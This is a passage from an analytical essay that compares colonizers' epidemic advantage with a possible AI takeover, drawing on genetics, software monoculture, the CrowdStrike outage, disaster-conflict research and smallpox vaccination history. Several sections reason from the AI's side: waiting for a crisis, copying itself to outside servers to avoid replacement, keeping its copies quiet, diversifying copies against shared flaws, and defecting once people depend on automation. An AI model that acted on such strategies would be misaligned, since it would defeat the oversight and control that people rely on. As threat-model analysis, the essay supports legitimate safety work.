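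One variant of an HLA gene had a frequency of 100 percent in the ancient group but 36 percent in the living one. In 10,000 simulations of the population's history, chance alone never produced so large a change. A model in which the variant became harmful after European contact produced a change that large in 26 percent of runs. The team estimated that the effective population size, roughly the number of people contributing genes to the next generation, fell by 57 percent about 175 years ago, around the time of the region's smallpox epidemics.

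These results partly support Black and partly suggest a different explanation. At this one site in the genome, the ancient population was more uniform than its descendants. But Lindo and colleagues suspect that the variant had spread because it helped against local diseases, and then became a liability when new ones arrived. If so, the problem was that the gene suited the wrong diseases, rather than uniformity itself, as Black argued. Lindo was cautious, answering "You can't say that" when asked in UChicago Medicine's *European epidemics left a genetic legacy in Native Americans* whether the old variant had made people more vulnerable to smallpox.

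Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022) are more skeptical in their later review, *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*. They argue that sharp local changes in a gene's frequency can also come from genetic drift, the random variation in which genes get passed on. They agree that HLA diversity is especially low among Indigenous Americans today, but nobody had yet measured whether it was equally low before contact. The HLA versions common today also tend to be ones that should bind strongly to fragments of viruses, which does not suggest weak defenses. Black's hypothesis may explain some of the deaths, but the evidence for it is still thin.

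### Software monoculture

It is much easier to argue that computers share a weakness than that people do. Two computers with the same version of a program have exactly the same flaws in it, whereas two people with similar HLA genes still differ in thousands of ways. Many computers running the same software form a software monoculture, in which one flaw can affect them all.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) makes the best-known argument against software monocultures. It focuses on Microsoft, whose Windows systems made up 94 percent of the US consumer market, and was published by a trade association that had long warned about Microsoft's monopoly. Geer and colleagues argued that spare equipment protects against random faults but not against "cascade failure", in which an attack spreads from machine to machine. A hospital can switch to a spare server when a disk breaks,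 but a worm (a program that copies itself across a network) that can get into the first server can also get into an identical spare. The only protection is to use different kinds of systems, just as farmers plant more than one crop. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

The benefit of software diversity is easy to misjudge. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw that somebody exploits. A country could run all its computers on one system, or divide them equally among four systems whose flaws are independent.

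| Outcome | One shared system | Four independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least some computers fail | 10% | 34.4% |
| At least half fail | 10% | 5.2% |
| All fail together | 10% | 0.01% |
| Expected share of computers lost | 10% | 10% |

The chance that all four systems fail is $0.1^4$, or 0.01 percent, which is a thousand times lower than the risk with one system. But the expected loss is the same. Diversity replaces a rare total failure with more frequent partial ones, so a company that cares only about average losses has little reason to pay for it. A society worried about a takeover has a much better reason, because it needs enough working computers to notice the attack and organize a response.

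Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later expressed doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of its billion or more possible victims, about 1 percent. Diversity also costs money, because staff have to learn to secure every system they run. Experts guarding one system may do better than amateurs guarding two.

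His other objection is that a network is only as secure as its weakest part, so each additional system gives an intruder another way in. The first row of the table shows the same effect. If a hospital needs all four systems to treat patients, diversity raises its risk of closing from 10 percent to 34.4 percent, but if any one of them is enough, the risk falls to 0.01 percent. Schneier also considers two or three systems far too few, compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grew. If flaws were independent, that would seem too pessimistic, since even a second system would cut the risk of total failure from 10 percent to 1 percent. But flaws are rarely independent, because computers need common standards to communicate.

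### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The largest recent failure of shared software involved no attacker. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for intrusions. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers' machines a small file describing new attack techniques to look for.

According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program received only 20. When it looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February. Nobody had noticed because every earlier file, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the program never had to read it.

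CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and had replaced it by 05:27, according to its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. In those 78 minutes, the file reached the about 8.5 million computers that it crashed, or more than 100,000 a minute. Smallpox had taken months to spread inland from the Mexican coast. A virus or a worm has to spread from one victim to the next, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had all agreed to accept its files automatically.

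Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The damage was large because so many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services, including airlines. A cap on Windows' market share like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would not have addressed the real problem, which was that critical organizations had chosen the same security product.

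Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. GeekWire reports that the fix was to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file. Microsoft released a tool that did the repair from a USB drive, but somebody still had to plug in the drive. By July 29, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online, a shortfall close to the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike then began sending such files to a small group of machines first, which would have caught this one.

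CrowdStrike's Mac and Linux customers were unaffected. Most AI data centers run on Linux, so a hostile AI could have kept working that morning while airlines could not. This resembles the asymmetry of an epidemic on a small scale, because the defenders were susceptible, the AI's own computers would have been safe, and the harm would have required no effort from the AI. But ten days is very little time to exploit an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and the people in charge of the affected organizations were all still alive and able to communicate by phone.

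### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The flaws exposed at most that share of websites, since some servers would have had other protections.

Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw such attempts. Somebody also published working attack code that week. Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that security agencies told organizations to install the fixes at once or disconnect their systems.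 Fadilpašić's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026) reports that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them.

Installing a fix was difficult. InfoQ found that people running servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether it had been installed. On October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further serious flaw, which would not get an emergency fix.

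On the day the fixes came out, Arghire described the attackers' activity as probing, which is not the same as breaking in. Quick fixes would have stopped many of the attackers, and the differences between servers that Schneier described may have stopped others. But a patient attacker could have broken in quietly and left a way to return, and the intrusion might go unnoticed for months. A lack of visible damage would therefore be better evidence about criminals in a hurry than about an AI preparing for a later takeover.

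The market share of a piece of software is a poor guide to how much damage a flaw in it will do. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers by itself, but somebody had to attack each PHP server, and the server's owner had a chance to act first.

An attacker who succeeds gains more than smallpox gave the Spaniards. Geer and colleagues note that hijacked computers save attackers the expense of buying their own. Smallpox killed Aztec warriors but did not add them to Cortés's army, whereas a captured server can run an AI's programs or attack other servers. Its capture both weakens the defender and strengthens the attacker, as a subject town's defection to the Spaniards did in 1521.

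### Whether AI removes the protection of diversity

If AI makes flaws like the ones in PHP easy to find, an attacker could look for a flaw in every system instead of hoping for one in a particular system.

In the earlier calculation, let $p$ be the chance that an attacker finds a usable flaw in any one system. The chance of breaking all four is $p^4$, which is 0.01 percent when $p$ is 10 percent, about 6 percent when $p$ is 50 percent, and about 66 percent when $p$ is 90 percent. Diversity makes total failure a thousand times less likely against a weak attacker but makes little difference against a very strong one.

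Even that is optimistic, because it treats the four searches as independent. An AI that is good enough to find a hidden flaw in one operating system is probably good enough to find one in the others. Let $c$ be the chance that an attacker has some way into every system, either through a component they share or through great skill. The chance of total failure is then

$$c + (1-c)\,p^4.$$

If $c$ is 5 percent and $p$ is still 10 percent, the result is just over 5 percent, about 500 times the original figure. Almost all of the danger comes from $c$, and adding a fifth or sixth operating system would not reduce $c$. Attackers combined flaws long before AI could help them. The Nimda worm of 2001 spread in five ways, though all of them were through Microsoft's products.

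Defenders can search with the same tools, and they can examine software before releasing it. If their searches cut $p$ to 2 percent, four independent systems would almost never fail together. But defenders also have to get fixes installed on every machine, because an attacker needs to find only one that was missed. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, the fix for the flaw it used had been available for six months, and many people had not installed it.

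Diverse software therefore offers less protection when vulnerabilities are easy to find, but it still offers some. An attacker has to write and test a separate attack for each system, and each attack is another chance for someone to notice. Diversity in how systems are run may matter more than the number of operating systems. For example, a hospital that can admit patients on paper has a backup that doesn't depend on software.

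### The uniformity of AI systems

Copies of an AI model are far more alike than any group of people, although the comparison so far has treated humans as the uniform population. Every copy has the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, so if one copy has a blind spot, all the others do too. In this respect, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would resemble a field of potatoes grown from a single plant more than they would the Aztec empire.

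A weakness found in one copy could therefore be exploited in all of them. The developer could study its own copy in private, looking for an input that makes the model refuse to act, reveal its plans or make a particular mistake. The Aztecs had no way to study Cortés like this. An AI might discover the same weakness in itself and remove it by retraining, but that takes computing power and could also change its goals.

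Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Some agreement is natural because certain wrong answers are more tempting, to people as well as models. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

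In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models grading other models' answers favor models similar to themselves. Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old. If the trend has continued, an AI used to supervise another may miss mistakes that it would also make. The shared weakness would then be on the human side, in the tools people depend on to detect a takeover.

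### The five conditions in both directions

A shared software flaw could help an AI against people or people against an AI. The second case would resemble malaria in Africa, which put the colonizers at a disadvantage.

| Condition | Flaw in software that people depend on | Flaw in a model whose copies attempt a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The losing side is susceptible | Partly, since settings and updates differ | Yes, since the copies are identical |
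| The other side is largely immune | Only if the AI's servers run different software | Largely, though many people may rely on the same model |
| The harm takes no plan or effort | True of an accident, but not of an attack | True of a malfunction, but not of a weakness people must look for |
| It comes before or during the contest | By luck, or if the AI saves the flaw for later | By luck, or if people find the flaw in time |
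| It damages leadership and coordination | It disrupts communications but leaves leaders alive | It could stop every copy, including any that direct the others |

The AI's advantage is weakest on the second condition. An AI can't catch smallpox, but it runs on an operating system and reaches the world through the same networks as everyone else. The CrowdStrike outage would not have affected it, but only because the faulty file was for Windows. A similar failure in Linux could have stopped the AI's data centers while office computers kept working.

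The fourth condition is the hardest for people to meet. A developer that finds a weakness in its own model would normally fix it, since criminals could use it too. The developer also may not know that a takeover is under way until it has lost access to the copies. An AI could also protect itself by training some of its copies differently, so that no single weakness affected them all. But those copies might then develop different goals, and people could try to turn some of them against the others.

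## Disasters, pandemics and wars as openings for an AI takeover

Even if no pathogen, blackout or software flaw gave an AI an advantage like the colonizers' immunity, it could still act while people were dealing with an unrelated disaster. Pizarro profited from the Inca civil war in this way. A window of vulnerability is a limited period in which defenders are less able than usual to notice or resist an attack.

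The claim that an AI could take advantage of a crisis is weaker than the claim that it would have an epidemic asymmetry, but it still depends on four conditions. Serious crises have to be common enough for the AI to expect one. They have to make people worse at detecting or resisting a takeover. The AI has to suffer less than its opponents, as it would in a pandemic but probably not in a long blackout. And it has to recognize the opportunity and be able to use it.

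Political scientists have spent decades studying whether disasters lead to wars. They have not studied AI takeovers, but their findings bear on how much a crisis helps an attacker.

### Disasters and civil war

*Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (Nel and Righarts, 2008) examined 187 countries and other political units between 1950 and 2000, and counted epidemics as disasters along with earthquakes, floods and storms. According to *Disasters may lead to civil war* (Disaster Prevention and Management, 2009), a unit that suffered one disaster was 30 percent more likely to experience violent civil conflict than a unit that suffered none. The increase was 50 percent for sudden disasters and about 18 percent for slow ones. These increases are relative, so if a country normally has a 2 percent chance of civil conflict in a given year, a 30 percent increase raises it to 2.6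 percent, or one extra conflict for every 167 disasters.

Other researchers found a weaker effect, or the opposite one. *Don't Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict* added disasters to a standard statistical model of civil war and found that countries hit by them had a lower risk. Omelicheva (2011), in *Natural Disasters*, found only marginal effects for some types of disaster. The country's prior condition, including the resilience of its institutions, explained far more.

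*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that scholars now mostly agree that climate-related disasters make violence more likely only under certain conditions, such as the exclusion of ethnic groups from power. *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (2020) reports that in the most vulnerable countries, almost a third of the armed conflicts that began between 1980 and 2016 did so within seven days of a disaster. Coincidence would account for some of these, because these countries have large populations and many of them have frequent disasters. In a country with ten well-spaced disasters a year, 70 days fall within a week of one, so about 19 percent of conflicts would follow a disaster by chance. The paper's case studies are more informative, and suggest that disasters mainly gave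 armed groups better opportunities rather than new grievances. An AI attempting a takeover would also be looking for such opportunities.

Disasters can also calm an ongoing war. *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints* (Ide 2023) studied 36 disasters that each killed more than a thousand people in a conflict zone. Half had no effect on the fighting, a quarter escalated it, and a quarter de-escalated it. Xie and colleagues report that fighting tends to ease when a disaster weakens the fighters, but that rebels tend to attack more when it weakens the state or benefits them. An AI whose computers kept running through a pandemic would be like rebels whom the disaster had spared.

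Immunity matters in modern epidemics too. Cervellati, Esposito and Sunde, in *Epidemic Shocks and Civil Violence* (2022), divided Africa into squares about 110 kilometers wide and followed each one monthly for two decades. Weather that suits malaria increased violence, but only where outbreaks are rare and most adults therefore lack acquired immunity. The violence came mostly during the acute phase, when infections were rising fastest. This is good evidence that an epidemic can disturb a society within weeks, though the violence was local and did not generally bring down governments.

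The closest match to an outside attacker comes from ancient Korea. Jun and Sethi (2021), in *Extreme weather events and military conflict over seven centuries in ancient Korea*, used a chronicle of three neighboring kingdoms to compare two explanations for war after droughts and heavy rains. A hungry kingdom might attack its neighbors out of desperation, or its neighbors might attack it because it was weak. Attacks on the weakened kingdom were much more common. A kingdom was more than twice as likely to be at war with a neighbor during a weather shock, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Ancient history sheds new light on connection between weather and war*, and food shortages seem to have reduced its ability to repel invaders. The result shows that crises attract attackers, but these invaders were kingdoms with armies of their own, so it doesn't show that a crisis lets a weak attacker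 win.

Sawada (2025), in *Natural Disasters, Asymmetric Exposure, and War*, offers a reason why the evidence is so mixed. In his model, two rivals with equal resources each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war. A disaster might leave one with 75 percent of its resources and the other with 25 percent, which raises the first rival's chance to 75 percent until the other recovers. The stronger side then has a reason to attack. But a side that knows it is more vulnerable may attack before any disaster comes, so the threat of disasters can cause wars in years when none occur. By the same logic, people who expected a pandemic to favor a hostile AI would have a reason to shut it down beforehand, and an AI that feared a blackout would have a reason to attack before one happened.

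An AI takeover may resemble a coup more than a civil war, since a few people already inside a government can seize it in days. Gerling (2017) argues in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* that mass protests in cities can give members of an autocratic elite an opening to remove their leader. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* reports that students who analyzed 150 countries over four decades found that rapid political and economic changes predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. An AI that already had access to a government's systems might exploit sudden disorder much as coup plotters do. An AI without that access would be more like the rebels in a civil war, who usually need years and often lose.

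### Europe after the Black Death

In his exchange with Barnett, Kokotajlo proposed checking whether small groups of outsiders often took over large regions in the turmoil of the Black Death. The plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, a loss comparable to Mexico's in 1520. Kokotajlo would accept frequent takeovers as good evidence that disease was very important in the Americas. He predicted that such takeovers had mostly not happened, though he had not yet read up on it.

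The prediction holds up well. The plague fueled violence, as *Climate-related migration and population health* notes, but small foreign forces did not take over the kingdoms of western Europe. One reason is that invaders caught the plague too. Louis I of Hungary, a powerful king, occupied the kingdom of Naples in early 1348 but left within months, partly because of the plague there. The English chronicler Henry Knighton wrote that a Scottish army gathered to invade England after hearing how many people were dying there, and that the plague then killed about 5,000 of the Scots. His figure is doubtful, but the story shows how an attacker can misjudge an opening.

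The best counterexample is the Ottoman Turks, who gained a great deal from other people's disasters without any special immunity. The Byzantine Empire had suffered from plague and was in its second civil war in little more than a decade when an earthquake wrecked the walls of Gallipoli in March 1354. Ottoman soldiers, whom one Byzantine faction had brought to Europe as allies, occupied the town almost at once and used it as a base for conquering the Balkans. But the Ottomans already ruled a neighboring state, and they did not take Constantinople for another 99 years.

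Small forces could also succeed before the plague. In 1311 the Catalan Company, a band of several thousand mercenaries, defeated the Duke of Athens and took over the duchy.

This result supports Kokotajlo's view of Cortés but weakens the argument about openings. If losing a third or more of the population rarely let outsiders take over, then disease alone is a poor explanation for the fall of Tenochtitlan, and a terrible crisis does little by itself to help a small attacker. The test is incomplete, however, because no small group with greatly superior weapons was waiting at Europe's borders in 1348, and an AI might have such an advantage.

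### COVID-19

COVID-19 affected almost every government within a few months, but it reached countries at different times. Mehrl and Thurner (2021) used these differences in timing in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*. They counted the battles in each country for each week from January 2018 to April 2020, and compared changes in countries that had recorded a first case or imposed a lockdown with changes in countries that had not yet done so.

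The pandemic had no clear effect on the number of battles worldwide. The estimates for lockdowns were consistent with anything from 3 fewer battles per country each week to 7 more. In the Middle East, however, lockdowns were followed by about 20 more battles per country each week. Foreign forces had cut back their operations in Iraq and Syria or left, and separatists in Yemen cited the government's failure to prepare for the virus when they declared self-rule. Battles became less frequent in Southeast Asia and the Caucasus after the first cases.

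The first weeks of the pandemic were a poor guide to the rest of it. *When Covid‐19 meets conflict* describes an initial fall in protests and riots, and then research that seems to point to an overall rise in conflict, though cause and effect are hard to establish. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war in September 2020, and Gugushvili and Mckee (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and war*, use that war to illustrate how a pandemic might change an existing conflict.

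An AI would probably rely more on computer intrusions than on battles, and criminals used the COVID-19 pandemic as an opportunity for such intrusions. The FBI's internet crime center received about 792,000 complaints in 2020, up from about 467,000 in 2019. Distraction explains only some of the increase, because complaints had been rising before the pandemic and people were spending more time online. In March 2020, a cyberattack forced a hospital in Brno to shut down its computer network and postpone operations. The hospital ran one of the Czech Republic's main COVID-19 testing laboratories. Starting that month, Russian spies used an infected update from the software company SolarWinds to enter American government networks, and nobody discovered them until December. They might have stayed hidden as long in a normal year, but a patient AI could hope to stay hidden for at least that long.

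The pandemic also made governments more powerful. Within weeks they had closed borders and ordered billions of people to stay at home. The US Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in emergency spending in March 2020, and Hungary's parliament let the prime minister rule by decree. Britain authorized a vaccine less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A government that can close every school and restaurant might also find it easier to close data centers. An AI that attacked in the spring of 2020 would therefore have faced overworked security staff but unusually decisive leaders. It might have done better in the first few weeks, before governments had organized a response, but it was also hard to tell then how serious the crisis would be.

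### Waiting for a crisis

Four crises since 1900 have seriously disrupted most of the major powers at once: the two world wars, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and COVID-19. That is a rate of about 3 percent a year, or a little over 2 percent if COVID-19 was too mild to count. Suppose, then, that a suitable crisis has a 2 percent chance of beginning in any year and lasts three years. A date chosen in advance falls inside a crisis if one began in the previous three years, and the chance of that is

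$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%.$$

If an AI can wait 20 years, the chance that at least one crisis begins in that time is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33 percent. Waiting makes an opening more than five times as likely, but about two times out of three the AI would still see no crisis begin.

The risk of discovery or replacement reduces this benefit, and AI companies now release new models every few months. Let $p$ be the yearly chance that a crisis begins and $r$ the yearly chance that people discover or replace the AI. If a crisis that begins in a given year comes just before any discovery or replacement, the chance that the AI sees one within 20 years is

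$$\sum_{k=0}^{19} p\,[(1-p)(1-r)]^k.$$

Each term is the chance that the AI lasts $k$ years without a crisis and one then begins in the following year.

| Yearly chance of discovery or replacement | Chance of seeing a crisis begin within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% |

The AI loses most of the benefit of waiting once it has a 20 percent chance of being removed each year. That figure is probably too low for a model that its developer expects to retire within two or three years. The AI could copy itself to servers outside the developer's control, but the copying might expose it. Replacement would matter less if the newer model had the same goals, which could happen if the older one had helped to train it.

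All the AI's copies would have to keep quiet too. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing the plan, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. Identical copies would tend to all keep the secret or all reveal it, though, so the true figure could be much lower.

On the other hand, an AI might gain from waiting even if no crisis came, because people may give it more work and more access every year, and robots may improve. An AI that expected this would have less need of a disaster. If it instead expected to become weaker relative to defenders or rival AIs, it might have to act without waiting for a disaster.

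### Handing over authority

A crisis could also lead people to give an AI power that it would otherwise have to seize. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world in which AI systems spread through companies, police forces and armies because they are useful. Some of them seek influence for its own sake, and at first their best way to get it is to behave well. Eventually people depend on automation so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects people to first reach this point during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest and a local shock can set off a chain of failures.

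As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a country could survive losing the AI systems that do 40 percent of its essential work in peacetime, but only 20 percent during a war. If AI's share of that work starts at 10 percent and rises by 2 percentage points a year, after 5 years the country could no longer recover from a general AI failure during a war, and after 15 years it could not recover from one in peacetime either. In the ten years between, only a failure during a war would be unrecoverable.

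In Christiano's account, AI systems stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a general failure, because the systems then stand to gain more from controlling what is left after a collapse than from behaving well. No AI has to pick a date and wait for it, and the systems' defection helps cause the collapse. The collapse doesn't have to be violent. A general might give an order to an automated army and find that it does nothing, and an attempt to regain control might fail for the same reason.

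Emergencies push people to hand decisions to machines. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so the army has adopted drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack. In 2020 England canceled its school exams because of the pandemic and used a statistical formula to help set students' grades. The formula lowered almost 40 percent of the grades teachers had proposed for school leavers. After protests, the government dropped it within a week.

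The English case is encouraging because people took the decision back quickly, but they could do so because the harm was obvious and the teachers' grades were still available. A system that distributed food or hospital beds well during a disaster would be much harder to give up, especially if the staff who used to do the job had gone. Emergency powers can last a long time even without AI. More than 20 years after the September 11 attacks, American presidents were still renewing the national emergency that George W. Bush declared in response.

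In his original essay, Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who do not. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who rebel.

### Whether the crisis is the real problem

Barnett doubted that an AI would happen to emerge in a world already in disarray, and asked whether, if one did, we should focus on whatever had caused the disarray.

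Kokotajlo's reply that wars are common anyway rests on what Cortés and Pizarro needed, which was local factions willing to join an outsider against the people in power. Ordinary wars and rebellions produce those too. If five unrelated kinds of crisis would serve an AI equally well, each with a 2 percent chance of beginning in a given year, the chance of at least one within 20 years rises from 33 percent to

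$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Even a fixed date would then fall inside a three-year crisis about 26 percent of the time. However, milder crises are also less useful to an AI. A civil war in one country gives it possible allies there but leaves every other government free to respond. That would mainly help an AI that could start with one weak state and expand from there, and few countries at war have many advanced chips or much spare electricity.

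If a takeover needs both a crisis and an AI able to exploit it, its probability is the chance of the crisis multiplied by the chance that an AI succeeds during one. Halving either number halves the risk, so limiting what an AI could do in a crisis deserves attention as well as preventing the crisis. Barnett's advice is most convincing for engineered pandemics, which would be catastrophic with or without a hostile AI and which governments can do a good deal to prevent. It is less convincing for wars, which governments have tried for centuries to prevent, with limited success. Restricting what an AI could do during a war is probably easier than preventing every war.

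## How the colonizers' disease advantage faded, and how fast a modern one would

A crisis helps an attacker only until the defenders recover or learn to protect themselves. Smallpox favored European colonizers for more than three centuries, but its effect shrank as people survived epidemics, learned to care for the sick and eventually obtained vaccines. An AI with a similar advantage would have to win before people could overcome that advantage.

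### Immunity and better care

In any one town, the Spaniards' disease advantage over the adults largely ended with the first smallpox outbreak, because the survivors were now immune and could nurse others when the disease came back. McCaa cites a native pictorial chronicle that records another smallpox epidemic in Mexico in 1538. A woman who had survived smallpox in 1520 was as safe from this one as any Spaniard, but her teenage children, born since, had no immunity.

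Each generation therefore had to go through its own outbreak. North Dakota Studies' *Smallpox Among Indian Tribes* describes a similar pattern among the Mandans and Hidatsas, two farming peoples on the upper Missouri River. Smallpox reached them by 1782, and within a few years disease and war had reduced their numbers by 75 percent. When smallpox returned in 1801, it killed fewer people, possibly because the earlier survivors were still immune. Few of those survivors could still have been alive when the next great epidemic came in 1837.

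Care improved too. Juan Bautista Pomar, a historian of Texcoco, wrote in the 1580s that people there had learned from experience to wrap up, sweat and use other remedies, and that they now recovered from smallpox. Sweating probably did little, but the Hopi epidemic of 1898–99 suggests that simple nursing could save many lives.

What people had learned about smallpox helped less against diseases they had never seen. Measles arrived in 1531, the first cocoliztli in 1545, mumps in 1550 and the second cocoliztli in 1576. McCaa thinks the two cocoliztli epidemics probably killed a larger share of the population than smallpox had in 1520. The chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo believed that remedies from Spaniards and clergy had saved many people in 1576. But Sahagún, writing that November, described people dying with nobody to bring them a jar of water, because charity had run out. Pomar's city, Texcoco,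 had shrunk from about 15,000 citizens to fewer than 600, though some may have moved away.

Inherited resistance did not protect people any faster. Collen and colleagues note that, despite many centuries of exposure, smallpox still killed an estimated 30 percent of the people it infected in Europe until vaccination.

### Inoculation

Inoculation was the first effective way to prevent smallpox. A doctor put material from a person with a mild case into a cut in a healthy person's skin. The patient usually became mildly ill and was then immune for life, but could die or give ordinary smallpox to others. People in parts of China, Africa and the Middle East had inoculated each other for centuries before colonial governments in the Americas adopted the practice.

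*Epidemics, indigenous communities, and public health in the COVID-19 era* (Few, 2020) follows the introduction of inoculation in Guatemala. During an epidemic in 1780, the physician José Flores inoculated 200 people in the capital and reported one death. In 1794 officials extended the program to Maya towns in the highlands. By then Flores had adopted a Maya beetle poultice that raised blisters that were easy to cut open, and officials had found that persuasion worked better than force. Few concludes that inoculation saved Maya lives but also gave the colonial state a new way into people's homes. The motives included tribute as well as compassion. In 1769, two physicians urging treatment for the poor warned that the Crown would otherwise lose "so many tributary vassals".

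In *Inoculation*, McCaa (1998) estimates that doctors in New Spain, the colony centered on Mexico, performed 70,000 or more inoculations in the mid-1790s. France had no more than that in the entire eighteenth century. The benefit depended on where people lived. Doctors inoculated about 11,000 people in the city of Guanajuato and about as many in its rural districts. Inoculated people made up almost four-fifths of those who fell ill in the city, but only a fifth in the countryside. If everyone who was inoculated fell mildly ill, about 3,000 people in the city caught smallpox naturally, compared with more than 40,000 in the countryside.

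### The Balmis expedition

In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a much milder disease, protects people against smallpox. Vaccination with cowpox was far safer than inoculation and could not start a smallpox epidemic. King Charles IV of Spain ordered an expedition to take the vaccine to his colonies. It sailed from La Coruña under the physician Francisco Xavier Balmis on November 30, 1803, almost three centuries after smallpox had reached Mexico.

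The vaccine did not survive long outside a body, so Balmis carried it in children. According to Andrade's *The Balmis expedition of 1803*, Balmis took 22 orphans and vaccinated them two at a time, using fluid from the blisters of the previous pair. Tarrago's *The Balmis-Salvany Smallpox Expedition* (2001) gives the number of orphans as 21. When Balmis ran out of children in Cuba, he bought three enslaved people to carry the vaccine to Mexico. His deputy, José Salvany, led a second party through South America until he died in what is now Bolivia in 1810. Both men set up local boards to keep the vaccine alive and record who had received it.

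Estimates of the expedition's reach vary widely. East Carolina University's *Chronology Smallpox and Balmis Expedition* (2017) credits Balmis with vaccinating about 100,000 children in Mexico, or 2 percent of its population. Discover Magazine's *The First Global Vaccination Expedition Set Sail in 1803* gives 100,000 to 150,000 people for North and South America combined. That may be too low, because Tarrago reports that Salvany's party vaccinated more than 56,000 people on the journey to Bogotá alone. Balmis claimed up to a million worldwide, counting the smaller expeditions that branched off from his. Even if he was right, most people in the Spanish empire remained unvaccinated, at least until the local boards reached them.

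Pérez Pérez and Vallejo (2023), in *The Smallpox Vaccine in Latin America*, found that local surgeons had introduced the vaccine in many colonies before Balmis's expedition arrived. In Puerto Rico, Francisco Oller had vaccinated more than 1,500 people before it landed.

The people who controlled the vaccine had their own reasons for spreading or withholding it. Spain was losing revenue as its colonial workforce shrank, and it paid for the expedition partly with taxes collected from Indigenous people. In Lima, doctors were selling the vaccine and had little interest in helping Salvany give it away. Di Liscia (2026), in *Instruments and agents of control*, reports that the vaccine reached Buenos Aires in 1805 in the bodies of enslaved people. Within a decade, vaccination there had lapsed for lack of money, and smallpox was spreading again.

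### The nations that Cass left out

On May 5, 1832, the US Congress passed the Indian Vaccination Act, which provided $12,000 to protect Native Americans on the frontier from smallpox. *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease* (Pearson, 2003) argues that the motive was more political than humanitarian. The government was planning to move another 72,000 Native Americans into areas where smallpox was raging, and vaccinating them made the removals easier to carry out. Doctors had vaccinated at least 17,000 people by February 1833 and between 39,000 and 54,000 by about 1840.

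The act let the secretary of war, Lewis Cass, decide which nations would receive the vaccine. He told his agent on the Missouri not to send a doctor farther upriver than the Mandans, and probably no farther than the Arikaras, who lived downriver from them. Read literally, that order allowed a doctor to visit the Arikaras, but nothing in the records suggests that one reached the Arikaras, the Mandans, or the Hidatsas.

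Historians disagree about the reason. One explanation is that the fur trade on the upper Missouri no longer paid, and another is that the doctors started too late in the year. Pearson rejects delay as the cause, because the commissioner of Indian affairs refused the agent's request to send the program back in 1833. She emphasizes that treaties of 1825 had labeled all three nations as aggressors. The program was not short of money. In *Vaccination—Indians*, the report that Cass sent to Congress in February 1833, the commissioner admitted that some tribes had not received the vaccine, yet he expected to have about $3,800 left over and asked to spend some of it on other medical care.

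Smallpox reached the upper Missouri four years later. According to North Dakota Studies' *Smallpox Epidemic of 1837*, about 2,000 Mandans lived in their villages that spring, and only 138 were alive by October. Although the vaccine had existed for 41 years, the Mandans were about as vulnerable as the people of Tenochtitlan had been. Tribes farther south were fairly well protected because doctors had vaccinated many of their people.

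### Defenses against a new disease today

COVID-19 vaccines came much faster. Britain authorized the first fully tested one on December 2, 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Access was again unequal. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

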